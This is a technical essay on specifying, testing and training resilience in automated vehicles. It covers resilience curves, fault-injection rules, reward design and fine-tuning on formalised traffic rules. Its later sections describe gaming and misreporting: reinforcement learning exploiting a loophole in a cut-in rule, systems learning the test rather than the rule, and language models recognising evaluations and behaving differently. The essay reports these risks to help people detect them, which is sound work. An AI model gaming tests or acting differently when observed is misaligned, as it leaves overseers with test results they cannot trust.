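A driverless shuttle that must not hit anyone after a sensor fails can meet that safety requirement by stopping permanently. A resilience requirement also specifies how much function the shuttle may lose, for how long, and what state it must return to. Many fault experiments end when the vehicle crashes, stops or finishes its route, so they can't show whether it recovers.

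### The curve of performance over time

Engineers describe resilience with a curve of performance before, during and after a disturbance. They usually give performance Q(t) as a fraction of its normal level, so 1 means full function and 0 means none. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of disruptions on a metro network, groups the common measures by what they summarise, such as the depth of the loss, its duration and the area between the curve and the normal level. The area is

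L = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt

from the start of the disturbance until performance is back to normal.

Suppose a shuttle that normally drives at 40 km/h loses a camera. It slows over 5 seconds to 16 km/h, which is 40% of its normal speed, stays there for 20 seconds while the camera restarts, and takes another 10 seconds to return to 40 km/h. The depth of loss is 60% and the recovery time is 35 seconds. The area is 0.6 × 5/2 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.6 × 10/2, or 16.5 seconds. The shuttle has therefore lost the equivalent of 16.5 seconds of normal driving and is about 183 metres behind where it would have been.

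A second shuttle responds to the same fault by stopping within 5 seconds. It stands still for 9 seconds and then takes 10 seconds to regain its speed.

| Measure | Shuttle that slows down | Shuttle that stops |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of loss | 60% | 100% |
| Recovery time | 35 s | 24 s |
| Area lost | 16.5 s | 16.5 s |
| Time below half speed | 22.5 s | 16.5 s |

The area is the same for both shuttles, a weakness of this measure that Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) point out in *RESMETRIC*. Depth favours the first shuttle, while both measures of time favour the second. A standard that requires "resilience" without naming a measure would let each manufacturer choose the measure that favours its vehicle.

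Koenig and colleagues also show how a measure can mislead. They compared four systems that use machine learning to identify gases in a pipeline while the sensors degrade. The system trained only once never reached the 80% accuracy threshold, yet it scored highest on a measure of how much resilience improves from one disruption to the next. When they changed the algorithm that detects dips in the curve, that system's score almost doubled.

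Recovery time also depends on where measurement starts. For the shuttle that slows down, it is 35 seconds from the fault, 30 from the moment it reaches its lowest speed, and 10 from the moment the camera works again. In *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026) trained software to mark the stages of a curve so that analysts would not each draw the boundaries differently. On simulated wireless networks in which one to three of four access points failed, the best models' errors in the overall resilience measures averaged less than 1%. On simulated airport queues, which the software had not seen in training, they ranged from 1.65% to 9.56%.

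The researchers set the network outages to last 20 or 40 seconds, so the total recovery time depends as much on that choice as on the network. At the airport, by contrast, runway capacity returns when the bad weather ends, but the airport still has to clear its queue. Testers should therefore separately report the recovery time measured from the end of the disturbance.

Speed alone is an incomplete measure of a vehicle's performance, because a stopped car has a speed of zero whether it is in a lay-by or in the fast lane. *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026) instead plots risk over time and measures its peak, its return to equilibrium and the accumulated exposure. A tester who plots both speed and risk can tell a safe stop from a dangerous one.

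Once the measure is fixed, an engineer can write a resilience clause in signal temporal logic. Counting from the moment of the fault, one such clause is

G[0,90](Q ≥ 0.3) ∧ F[0,60] G[0,30](Q ≥ 0.95)

where F means "eventually". The shuttle must always keep at least 30% of its normal speed, and within 60 seconds it must begin a period of 30 seconds at 95% or more. Without the last condition, a shuttle that speeds up for a moment and then slows down again would pass. The first shuttle satisfies the clause with a robustness value of 0.05, and the second violates it with a value of −0.3. The run has to continue for 90 seconds after the fault, or the monitor can't give a verdict on recovery.

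### From "safely manage failure modes" to a test

In Regulation 2022/1426, the European Commission gives "The ADS shall safely manage failure modes" as an example of a requirement that failure scenarios should assess. The regulation defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the end of a component's or system's intended behaviour. In fault injection, testers cause a fault on purpose and observe whether a failure follows and how the vehicle responds.

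For a car with belted passengers, an engineer might make these choices:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Fault | Interrupt the data connection of the front camera |
| Timing | 5 seconds before the car ahead brakes, 1 second before, and during braking |
| Duration | 0.2 seconds, 2 seconds and permanent |
| Driving situation | Following a car at 50 km/h, with a lay-by 150 metres ahead |
| Permitted fallback | Continue with the remaining sensors, or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre |
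| Oracle | No contact, correct warnings, a suitable stop and no restart before the fault is gone |

The approval authority has to check how the automated driving system (ADS) reacts to a fault in any individual unit. It does this by feeding in the signals that the unit would produce if it had failed internally. The Commission's form for the results has a heading for tests "under single failure", so the check does not clearly include combinations of faults. Testing combinations would also take many more tests, because a vehicle with 40 units has 40 single faults of each kind but 780 pairs.

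A camera fault that may be harmless on an empty road could cause a crash if it occurs one second before the car ahead brakes. Testers should also vary how long the fault lasts, using durations on both sides of the system's own time limit. In the European Commission's valet-parking test for a lost wireless link, testers wait, if necessary, until the vehicle treats the interruption as permanent. If that takes 2 seconds, a vehicle at the 30 km/h limit for valet parking travels 17 metres in that time. Testers should therefore try interruptions slightly shorter and slightly longer than 2 seconds, with an obstacle inside those 17 metres.

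**Fallback.** The minimal risk manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, which the regulation defines as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The ADS should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², unless the failure is severe, and stop "in the safest possible place". Stopping from 50 km/h at that rate takes 24 metres and leaves the car in its lane. To reach the lay-by, the car would have to drive on for 150 metres without its front camera. The regulation requires the ADS to consider traffic and infrastructure but does not rank these two options, so the tester must agree beforehand with the authority which one counts as a pass.

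Where a vehicle stops is also a problem in the United Nations rules. SAE's *ADS* (2026), the engineering association's comment on the reporting duties, notes that manufacturers need not report a vehicle that reaches its fallback condition in an unsafe location, a term the UN text does not define.

A monitor serves as the test oracle. It first checks that the fault took effect at the planned moment, and can then check for contact, missing warnings and excessive braking. After the tester reconnects the camera, the monitor checks that the car waits for the required confirmation before it moves off, and measures how long it takes to drive on. The vehicle's own log is too coarse for short intervals because the regulation allows each timestamp to be off by up to one second either way, so two events half a second apart could be logged in the wrong order.

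The official valet-parking tests mostly omit restoring normal conditions after a fault or disturbance. Testers do uncover a sensor they have covered and remove an obstacle they have placed in the vehicle's path, but none of the four failure tests, which involve the wireless link, a sensor, the car park's equipment and the vehicle itself, includes a step that repairs the fault. Unless the authority adds a criterion for recovery, a car that stops safely and never moves again could pass all four.

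However, a general provision of the 2022 regulation requires tests to confirm that the vehicle does not disrupt traffic, for example by "blocking the lane because of too many MRMs" (minimal risk manoeuvres). This is in effect a resilience requirement, since a car that stops for every brief sensor fault would fail it. But it sets no numerical limit, and a track test with a handful of injected faults cannot show how often the vehicle would stop in a year of driving.

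### Disturbances without a broken part

Disturbances can also degrade a vehicle's performance when every component works. ISO 34502 sorts them by whether they affect perception, traffic or vehicle control. They complement the EU's failure scenarios.

| Disturbance | Example | Possible measure of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Low sun hides the lane markings | Time until the vehicle detects them reliably again |
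| Traffic | A car cuts in and shortens the gap | Time until the safe distance is restored |
| Vehicle control | A gust pushes the vehicle sideways | Time until it is back in the middle of the lane |

Participants in the seminar that Burton and colleagues organised proposed measuring resilience with quantities from control theory, including settling time and overshoot. Suppose a gust pushes a car 40 centimetres to the right of the lane's centre. The car steers back, passes the centre by 10 centimetres, and stays within 5 centimetres of it from 3 seconds after the gust onwards. Its settling time is 3 seconds and its overshoot is 25% of the original deviation.

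A clause that sets a maximum recovery time also needs a limit on braking, because faster recovery is not always better. If one car cuts in 20 metres ahead of another while both are travelling at 100 km/h, the gap is 28 metres short of the 48 metres that the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model gives for this speed. The rear car can regain the missing distance in about ten seconds by driving 10 km/h slower. Braking hard would be quicker but might endanger the traffic behind it.

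Much of *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Langford, 2022) is about perception disturbances. The thesis defines a system as robust if noise in its surroundings has little effect on it, and resilient if it can adapt to adverse conditions to avoid failure. In one experiment, software added artificial raindrops to the images given to a neural network that had classified 91% of its test images correctly. Some drops left the classification unchanged, while others of a different size or position made the network misidentify a car or a deer, and nobody could tell in advance which drops would cause errors.

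A search program called Enki therefore evolved raindrops to have as many different effects on the network as possible. After 30 generations, it found that large drops near the centre of the image gave the widest range of results. Enki's conditions caused more errors than randomly generated ones, both for this network and for one that detects objects in road scenes. Langford then retrained the image classifier on altered images, and its accuracy improved on both Enki's altered images and randomly generated ones.

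These experiments measured loss of accuracy rather than recovery, because the network processes each image once and has no later state to return to. The thesis addresses recovery with a small rover that has a camera and an ultrasonic range finder. Additional models, called behaviour oracles, predict how well the vision network will perform in the current conditions, so that the rover can change its behaviour before a bad detection causes trouble. Unlike a test oracle, they work while the system is running and do not assess whether it meets a standard.

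### What fault-injection studies have measured

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) ran driving software on the kind of small computer found in vehicles and connected it to the CARLA simulator. This set-up, known as hardware-in-the-loop testing, can expose delays and computing errors that a pure simulation may miss. The experiments delayed camera images, misaligned cameras and flipped individual bits in the processors. The table gives the share of successful drives when a modular driving system lost some of its camera images.

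| Images lost | Sharp turn | Following a vehicle | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 2% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 5% | 96% | 98% | 74% |
| 10% | 89% | 94% | 55% |

Each camera takes ten images a second, so a 10% loss removes about one image per second. A tester who injected this fault only while the car was following another car would have concluded that it had little effect.

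The main purpose of the study was to generate such tests automatically. A language model receives an ordinary scenario and a specification of the fault's type, severity and start time, and writes a scenario in which the fault takes effect. After fine-tuning on 600 examples, 96% of the model's programs for the modular system compiled and 93% of those ran, so 89% of all programs ran, compared with 55% for a single attempt by a language model without this method. The generated tests reproduced the main trends, but they made the system look somewhat better than it was at overtaking with 10% of images lost, giving a success rate of 62% instead of 55%.

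Yuan and Kurdahi also had fine-tuning examples revised if the fault did not visibly worsen the driving, sometimes by making the fault more severe. This is sensible for finding weaknesses but would be a poor basis for a conformance test, because if a system coped perfectly with a fault, the researchers would strengthen the fault until the system no longer coped. The measure of success also does not distinguish a car that swerves, recovers and reaches its destination from one that never left its course.

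Other experiments inject the effect of a fault, regardless of its cause. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) records a driving program's actions on an empty road and replays them when there are obstacles, so that the car behaves as though it had not detected them. The experiment tests whether a separate safety layer prevents the collision and whether it brakes more than necessary. Because the recorded actions replace the program's own decisions, the experiment can't show whether the program would have detected the obstacle a second later and recovered by itself.

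*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies fault injection to high-level commands. Its software is meant to reject commands that are safe at the moment but would make the mission impossible later. For example, staying in the left lane may be safe but cause the car to miss its exit. The software checks commands before they are carried out, so this work concerns prevention more than recovery.

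The clearest measurement of recovery comes from software systems. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) describes a test system with six components, including a language model, a document search and a program that calls external tools. The researchers defined 23 faults, such as gradually increasing delays and corrupted numbers in messages between components. They ran each scenario 100 times with and without each protective measure, and recorded how many components the failure reached, what share of requests it affected, how quickly the system detected it and how long recovery took on average.

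| Study | Disturbance | Main measures | Recovery measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langford | Raindrops and other image disturbances | Accuracy and detection rate | No, though the rover adapts while running |
| Yuan and Kurdahi | Lost images, misaligned cameras, computing errors | Completed drives | No |
| *Synergistic Simplex* | Missed obstacles | Collisions, unnecessary braking | No |
| *Compound AI System Reliability* | 23 software faults | Spread, detection time, recovery time | Yes |
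| Strzoda and colleagues | Failed access points, severe weather | Shape of the performance curve | Yes, but not for an autonomous system |

Experiments on single components are also limited because an error can grow or disappear as it moves through the system. *Argus* (2025), which presents a tool that monitors driving systems for hazards and intervenes, cites this as a reason to study the resilience of the whole system. It also describes MAVFI, an earlier tool for drones that monitors speed and time to collision and signals when to stop an error from spreading. Testing the drone's camera alone would not show whether MAVFI works.

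### Tolerance rules in finance

Financial regulators' resilience clauses are closer to the three-part requirement than the vehicle rules are. The operational-resilience chapter of the UK Financial Conduct Authority's handbook requires banks, insurers and some other firms to identify their important business services, such as payments. For each service, the firm must set an impact tolerance, the greatest disruption it could accept, which must include a length of time. The firm must be able to stay within this tolerance during a severe but plausible disruption, and must test this with scenarios that vary in type, severity and duration.

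A bank might decide that customers can go without payments for at most four hours. The test scenario could be the loss of its main data centre on a payday, and the oracle checks whether the outage lasts longer than four hours. The clause doesn't prescribe a backup data centre or any other solution, so it also applies to banks with different designs.

However, the firm chooses its own tolerance, and a generous one is easy to meet. Supervisors can challenge it, or regulators can set it themselves. Under international principles for payment systems and clearing houses, for example, plans should enable critical computer systems to resume operation within two hours of a disruption. What counts as "severe but plausible" is also a matter of judgement, as is "reasonably foreseeable" in the EU's vehicle rules.

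The tolerance applies to a service, not a machine. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction for automated transport. A vehicle that stops on the shoulder after a failure may be safe, but its passengers still need another way to travel, and someone has to recover the vehicle. The report therefore recommends setting resilience requirements for the service first, then using them to derive requirements for vehicles and other components.

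Suppose six shuttles drive a 30-minute loop, so that one arrives every 5 minutes, and the operator sets a maximum wait of 12 minutes. If one shuttle fails and pulls into a lay-by, the longest wait rises to 10 minutes and the service stays within its tolerance, although the shuttle has not recovered. If the same shuttle stops in a single-lane tunnel, the other five get stuck behind it and the service fails. The result depends on where the shuttle stops, which vehicle regulations leave vague.

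This kind of time limit can't replace the safety requirements. A bank can usually lose a service for an hour without physical danger, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second it is without control. An automated transport service needs limits in seconds for responding to a fault and in minutes for restoring the service.

### Faults that nobody listed

A more basic objection is that resilience concerns surprises, and a fault on a known test list is not a surprise. Developers who know that the authority will disconnect the front camera can write a special response for that case. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish resilience to events that the designers planned for from resilience to events beyond the design, which they consider much harder to achieve. They also mention failures that arise when many normal variations add up, without any single cause. Fault injection will not produce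 these failures because it starts by breaking something. Mpidi Bita and colleagues similarly distinguish fault tolerance, which usually targets errors identified in advance, from tolerance of disruptions that nobody can fully predict.

One way to test recovery is to simulate the effects of faults instead of their causes. Dirt, glare, a loose cable and a programming error can all make an obstacle disappear from the list of objects that the planning software receives. Deleting the obstacle from that list covers all four, along with any unknown cause that has the same effect. The list can have only a few basic types of error: missing, invented, misplaced or late objects. But these errors can occur in any combination, and alongside other faults. For example, a drop in supply voltage might corrupt the list and weaken the brakes at the same time.

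Strzoda and colleagues judge a system by how far its performance falls and for how long, whatever the cause. Financial tolerances work the same way. The oracle therefore does not depend on the list of faults, and testers can also apply it to an incident in service that none of them foresaw. It does not help them choose what to inject.

An authority can also test vehicles with faults it has not disclosed to developers. If the developers have prepared for camera and radar failures, the authority might make the clocks of two computers drift apart. If a vehicle copes with ten such faults, its ability to recover is probably not limited to the faults its developers prepared for. The result still can't be used to estimate how often the vehicle will fail under unforeseen faults, because the 3/n rule requires a random sample of the faults that will occur, and nobody knows what those are.

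Burton and colleagues conclude that for unforeseen disturbances, much of the responsibility moves from the designers to the running system, which has to detect that something is wrong and adapt. Testers can examine that ability directly. A manufacturer that relies on a backup system already has to explain to the authority how the vehicle switches to it. Cutting power to the main computer in the middle of a bend shows whether the backup can take over and stop the car without help from the failed part. That ability would be useful against many faults that nobody has listed.

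## Training and fine-tuning on formalised rules

A monitor that checks whether a shuttle has recovered from a fault can also help train the shuttle. Developers can turn the monitor's score into a reward or use it to rank several answers from a language model. They can also generate training scenarios from the standard's clause. A mistake in a formula matters more in training than in testing, because the system may learn to behave as the mistaken formula requires.

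### Robustness values as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts the system to collect as much reward as possible over time. Robustness values seem well suited for use as rewards because they measure by how much a run satisfied or violated a rule.

Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, trained part of a driving system on three German motorway rules. Many reinforcement-learning systems contain an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Huang and colleagues replaced the actor with a conventional motion planner, which selects the trajectory with the lowest cost. They trained the critic with robustness values as rewards and used its output as the planner's cost. Because the critic estimates future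 reward, the planner can reject a trajectory that is legal now but likely to cause a violation later, such as accelerating into a gap that is about to close.

The paper compares this planner with an untrained one, using 100 scenarios from the highD motorway recordings. It includes heatmaps and training curves but no counts of violations or goals reached, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

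In an earlier study from the same university, *Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff made 2,000 scenarios of 40 seconds each from highD, using 70% for training and the rest for testing. In each scenario, the learning system replaced a recorded vehicle. The rules were to keep a safe distance, not to brake abruptly without reason and to keep to the speed limits.

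The main rewards were 50 points for reaching the goal, −20 for a collision or for leaving the road, and −10 for running out of time. Breaking traffic rules carried a separate penalty of 1 for every time step in which the vehicle broke any of them, and training had to keep the total penalty below 7.5. With steps of 0.04 seconds, that allows about 0.3 seconds of violation per run, or somewhat more if the violations come late in the run, when they count for less. Wang and colleagues also tried a limit of zero, but training did not converge.

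| Training method | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal | Compliance with all three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, more cautious | 3.0% | 2.4% | 91.2% | 91% |
| Wang and colleagues, less cautious | 1.8% | 1.5% | 91.3% | 89% |
| Earlier method, more cautious | 4.0% | 45.9% | 47.3% | 91% |
| Earlier method, less cautious | 2.4% | 11.3% | 81.0% | 91% |

All four systems complied with the rules more often than the recorded human drivers, while a system trained without the rules had 0% compliance. But one system with 91% compliance left the road in almost half its runs, because none of the three rules requires staying on the road. Both methods also had more collisions in the "more cautious" setting, where caution refers only to breaking the rules. Compliance rates alone would not have revealed these differences, because they were almost equal across the four systems.

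Wang and colleagues based the reward only on whether the car satisfied the rule at each time step. Rewards based on the robustness value carry more information but can have unwanted effects. At 100 km/h, for example, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model requires a gap of about 48 metres. A gap of 60 metres then has a robustness value of 12 and a gap of 200 metres a value of 152, so the reward grows as the car falls further behind. Halder and colleagues, whose planner minimises rule violations, count only negative values, so any trajectory that satisfies the rule receives no penalty.

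Average robustness can also be misleading, because a system with a higher average may break the rule more often. For example, a system with a robustness value of 10 in half its runs and −1 in the other half averages 4.5 but breaks the rule half the time, while a system with a constant value of 1 never breaks it. For this reason, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) maximises the probability of satisfying the rule rather than average robustness.

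The standard value for a rule of the "always" type also depends only on the worst moment. A car that crosses a lane marking by a metre gets the same value whether it returns or stays there, so returning does not increase the reward. Halder and colleagues therefore combine the size of a violation with its duration.

Conditional clauses need particular care. As in the worked example, a vehicle can escape the EU's cut-in duty by speeding up as the other car moves over, because this lowers the time to collision below the threshold at which the duty applies. At a closing speed of 40 km/h and a gap of 14 metres, an extra 5 km/h is enough. If the training software treats the monitor's missing verdict as "no penalty", speeding up lets the vehicle avoid being penalised. Reinforcement learning could find this loophole by accident because it tries many actions. The reward should therefore penalise every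 collision, including those below the threshold.

### How reward machines keep track of a rule

Many rules depend on what happened earlier. If a robot may leave its work area for up to one second, being outside is acceptable after half a second and a violation after two. The robot's position is the same in both cases, but standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the reward. Developers could give the system its entire history, but the history quickly becomes too much data.

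A reward machine stores only what matters for the rule. It has a few states, moves between them when certain events occur, and assigns rewards to these moves. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) gives the example of a simulated agent that has to pick up a key and then open a door. The machine can start in a "no key" state and move to "has key" when the agent picks up the key. Opening the door completes the task only from the "has key" state. The paper also uses formulas in signal temporal logic (STL) to trigger the moves. One such formula can detect that training is stuck in unhelpful behaviour, and the machine then ends the attempt.

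Bozkurt and colleagues build the machine directly from the STL formula and add clocks to track time limits. In their example, a system has to reach a position between 3 and 5 and return within one second whenever it leaves that range.

Suppose the system has reached the stretch and earns 0.1 per reading when nothing is outstanding. Each reading outside the stretch creates an obligation to return, with its own clock. The machine transfers half of its free weight to this obligation, and that weight earns nothing until the system returns. In a simple version without allowance for measurement errors, the machine works like this:

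| Position | Time since last reading | Obligations after the reading | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | – | None | 0.1 |
| 5.4 | 0.2 s | A, clock at 0 s | 0.05 |
| 5.2 | 0.6 s | A at 0.6 s, B at 0 s | 0.025 |
| 4.8 | 0.3 s | Both met, A at 0.9 s and B at 0.3 s | 0.1 |

If the last reading had come after 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3, A's clock would have shown 1.1 seconds. The system would have met B but missed A, permanently losing half the weight, and could then have earned at most 0.05 per reading. The learning software receives the obligations and their clocks along with the position, so the system can learn to hurry when a deadline is close.

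The full version also rewards keeping a margin. In Bozkurt and colleagues' example, a position 0.1 inside the boundary counts as 60% inside and 40% outside, as if the measurement might be wrong. They prove that a system earning the maximum total reward satisfies the formula with probability 1.

The reward-machine method was tested on five simulated tasks, including a cart with a pole, robot arms and a robotic hand. The system had to visit a region on one side, then one on the other, without ever going too far out. In a harder version, it also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting either region. The alternative methods used robustness values as rewards, with either a list of up to 500 past observations or a neural network with memory. Without the time limit, they were competitive in one of the five tasks. With it, they did much worse, while systems trained with reward machines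 still satisfied the rule in all or nearly all runs.

The paper's printed formula for the centre requires the position to be at least 2 and at most −2, which is impossible. This is presumably a misprint, because the trained systems could not otherwise have satisfied the rule. If the training code had contained the same error, every visit to a target region would have violated the rule, and the system might have learned to avoid both regions.

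Memory is the main limitation. Bozkurt and colleagues limited the machine's memory to 50 obligations, and it discards any beyond that, along with their rewards. A vehicle that takes 25 readings per second and has three seconds to restore a safe distance could create 75 obligations before the first deadline. The researchers suggest storing time intervals instead of individual readings.

*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) uses the formula to plan a timetable. If a robot has to reach regions A and B within 160 steps, it might schedule A for step 35 and B for step 120. The robot then earns rewards for meeting each subgoal, and the critic estimates which timetables are promising. Across five simulated environments, this raised task success by an average of 31.6% over the best alternative.

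The method doesn't cover rules of the form "whenever this happens, do that within a time limit", such as the rule about returning to the stretch. It could handle a resilience clause that requires the vehicle to regain its speed within 60 seconds of a single fault at a known time and keep it for 30 seconds. A reward machine is more suitable for faults that may occur repeatedly.

### Ranking a language model's answers with a model checker

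Developers can fine-tune a language model on pairs of answers in which one is better. A method called direct preference optimisation makes the better answer more likely relative to the other. People usually decide which answer is better, but Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, used traffic rules to make the choice automatically:

1. They asked Llama2-7B, a small language model from 2023, for the steps of a driving task, such as turning right at a traffic light.

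2. The model restated the steps in fixed terms, such as "car from left" and "pedestrian at right", with four possible actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.

3. Software converted the steps into a controller, a small state machine that chooses an action from what the car observes.

4. The software combined the controller with a model of the junction, in which the light changes and cars and pedestrians come and go.

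5. A model checker, a program that examines every possible sequence of states, counted how many of 15 traffic rules the controller always obeyed.

6. For each pair of answers to the same task, the one that obeyed more rules became the preferred answer.

Ten answers to one task give up to 45 pairs. Yang and colleagues collected about 3,000 pairs in total.

Before fine-tuning, the model's instructions for turning right were to check for traffic from the left, then check for pedestrians, and then turn. The model checker found a sequence in which the light turns red and a car arrives from the left while the first car is still checking for pedestrians. The controller doesn't check the left again, so the first car turns into the other car's path. Yang and colleagues argue that a person would hardly notice this case. After fine-tuning, the model's instructions were to check both sides in the same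 step.

The controllers satisfied nine of the 15 rules (60%) before fine-tuning and about 14 (above 90%) after it. They also satisfied a larger share of the rules on driving tasks that were not in the training data. When Yang and colleagues ran controllers in the CARLA simulator, each of the five rules they reported was satisfied in a larger share of runs after fine-tuning.

The right-turn example also shows how much the result depends on the list of rules. The fine-tuned model's instructions begin with observing the traffic light, but the turn doesn't depend on its colour and the car never has to stop. Where American law allows a right turn on red, drivers generally have to stop first. The controller still satisfied all 15 formal rules. One forbids going straight without a green light but doesn't cover turning. Another requires the car to stop "eventually" when there is a pedestrian, with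 no time limit, so a car could satisfy it by driving past the pedestrian and stopping at the next junction.

Counting rules also gives them equal weight, so a controller that breaks only the rule on red lights ranks above one that breaks two minor rules. A controller that never moves satisfies every rule of the form "do not turn if...", so the list also needs rules about completing the task.

Results from such an old model are weak evidence about the mistakes current models would make, but the method doesn't depend on the model. Any oracle that can compare two runs can produce training pairs. For example, the checks that Anand and colleagues derived from office manuals could rank two attempts by an agent to order a monitor.

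### Practice scenarios from clauses

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and use a clause to decide what the system practises. The logical scenario for a cut-in provides thousands of cases on both sides of the threshold, many of them rare in recorded traffic. By practising these cases, the system learns something about the clause even from a simple reward for arriving without a collision.

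Curriculum learning starts with easy cases and moves on to harder ones. Peiss, Wohlgemuth and colleagues combined it with traffic rules to train a driving system, noting that it can simplify and speed up learning. For cut-ins, a developer could start with gaps of 1.5 times the threshold and reduce them as the vehicle improves.

A search program can supply the hardest training cases by finding situations in which the current system breaks the rule. The system continues training on these situations, and the search starts again. In Langford's experiments with artificial raindrops, the retrained image classifier also improved on randomly generated raindrops, which suggests that such training can help beyond the cases found.

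The starting state of every training scenario needs checking for violations. If a run begins with the car already too close to the one ahead, the training software penalises the car for a violation it didn't cause. Wang and colleagues made sure that each run began without a violation.

*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* points out that ordinary reinforcement learning explores at random and does not automatically comply with traffic rules. Krasowski and Althoff therefore build the formal rules into the learning method to make compliance provable. The proof covers only the formulas, so it can't correct a formula that wrongly defines when two ships are meeting head-on.

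### When rules conflict

Sometimes a vehicle can't obey every rule. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a broken-down vehicle blocks a car's lane. The car can stay in its lane and wait, or cross the lane boundary and drive past. Halder and colleagues rank avoiding a collision first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. For each trajectory, they then grade the size of each violation on a scale with a few levels, where 0 means no violation.

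| Trajectory | Collision (0–1) | Lack of progress (0–6) | Leaving the lane (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes, does not fully return | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Passes slightly further, does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stays in the lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Stays in the lane and hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The comparison is lexicographic, so a lower-ranked rule counts only if the trajectories tie on every rule above it. The first trajectory ranks highest because it ties with two others on collision and progress, then does better on lane keeping.

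Without the steps, the third trajectory would rank first because it makes slightly more progress than the others. Any advantage on a higher-ranked rule, however small, would outweigh all the rules below it. Halder and colleagues give the example of costs of 3.005 and 100 ranking ahead of 3.006 and 2, because the first cost is 0.001 lower. They also note that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h instead of 1 km/h may make no practical difference, while exceeding it by 10 km/h clearly does.

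The steps also make it possible to combine the costs into one number. With the ranges in the table, a suitable formula is

32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + leaving the lane

The lower rules cannot outweigh a higher one, because leaving the lane adds at most 3 and the two lower penalties together add at most 27. The five trajectories score 5, 6, 7, 20 and 48.

Halder and colleagues use such a number to plan individual trajectories. It can fail in reinforcement learning because training minimises its average over many runs. Suppose one system always leaves its lane by one step, while another stays in its lane but collides in 1% of runs. If they are otherwise equal, their average penalties are 1 and 0.32, so training favours the system that collides. Larger weights reduce the problem, but a rare enough collision will always have a lower average penalty. A separate limit on collisions,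 like the one Wang and colleagues set for rule violations, is a better safeguard. Preference training also avoids the weights, since it requires only a judgement of which of two answers is better. Yang and colleagues could have compared answers by their most important violation instead of by the number of rules obeyed.

Someone still has to choose how the rules are ranked. A developer might put progress above lane keeping, while the law may forbid crossing a solid line even to pass an obstacle. Halder and colleagues say that deliberate violations should require approval from a safety operator or an automated verification system. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. The test oracle also has to use the agreed ranking, or it will fail a vehicle for behaving as it was trained to.

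### Learning the test instead of the rule

The main objection to training on formalised standards is that the system may learn to pass the test without learning what the standard requires. Training is partly meant to teach the system to pass, and if a formula captured a clause perfectly and the scenarios covered every situation, a system trained to pass would also be safe in the way the clause requires. But formulas have gaps and scenarios cover only some situations, so a system can pass without being safe in that way.

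A system might memorise individual scenarios instead of learning the rules. Wang and colleagues held out 600 scenarios for testing, and Yang and colleagues tested on new driving tasks. Such a split helps only if the test data really differ from the training data. Wang and colleagues' 2,000 scenarios total about 22 hours, but highD contains only 16.5 hours of recordings. Some scenarios therefore probably show the same traffic from a different car's position, and may appear in both the training and test sets. Splitting the data by recording site would be stricter. For generated scenarios, developers can reserve whole combinations of conditions for testing, such as motorcycles cutting in from the left in rain.

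Testing a system on new scenarios can't show whether it has learned only the formula. None of the results from Wang, Yang or Bozkurt and their colleagues covers a rule that was absent from training. Yang and colleagues expect some overfitting and consider it useful because it makes the answers more likely to satisfy critical rules. That benefit is limited to the rules on the list, and the car that turns right without stopping is an example of the risk.

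Researchers could measure how training on some rules affects compliance with others by holding out one rule at a time. With 15 rules, they would train 15 versions of the system, each on 14 rules, and test each version on the rule left out. A rise in compliance with the held-out rules would show that the system had learned something more general, while a fall would show that training on some rules had reduced compliance with others. A manufacturer can't leave a legal duty out of a finished product, but it can have two teams formalise the clause separately, then train on one formalisation and test on the other.

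A system may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen deliberately made its diesel cars do. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software used the steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise an official emissions test, and turned on full emission controls only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Changing the speeds in the laboratory test might not have exposed this, but researchers who measured emissions on the road found high values.

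A learned system could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. If every cut-in during training begins 26 metres ahead on an empty, straight road, a neural network may learn to react to that scene rather than to cars that cut in. Language models can also reason about whether a task is a test, and some recent models show signs of recognising that they are being evaluated. This makes good test results weaker evidence of how they behave outside tests, though it does not prove that they behave worse there.

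Testers can check whether a system behaves differently when it recognises a test by running the same situation with and without signs of testing. A vehicle could meet the same cut-in at the start of a short test scenario and twenty minutes into an ordinary simulated drive. A software agent could receive the same request first with obviously invented names and then with realistic company data. If compliance drops in the more ordinary setting, the usual test result is too favourable. Equal compliance doesn't rule out a difference, because the system may have recognised a sign of testing that the testers forgot to remove.

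### Separating training from conformance tests

Developers have to know the clause, so they can't be kept from training on it. A useful separation hides everything else that could give away the test:

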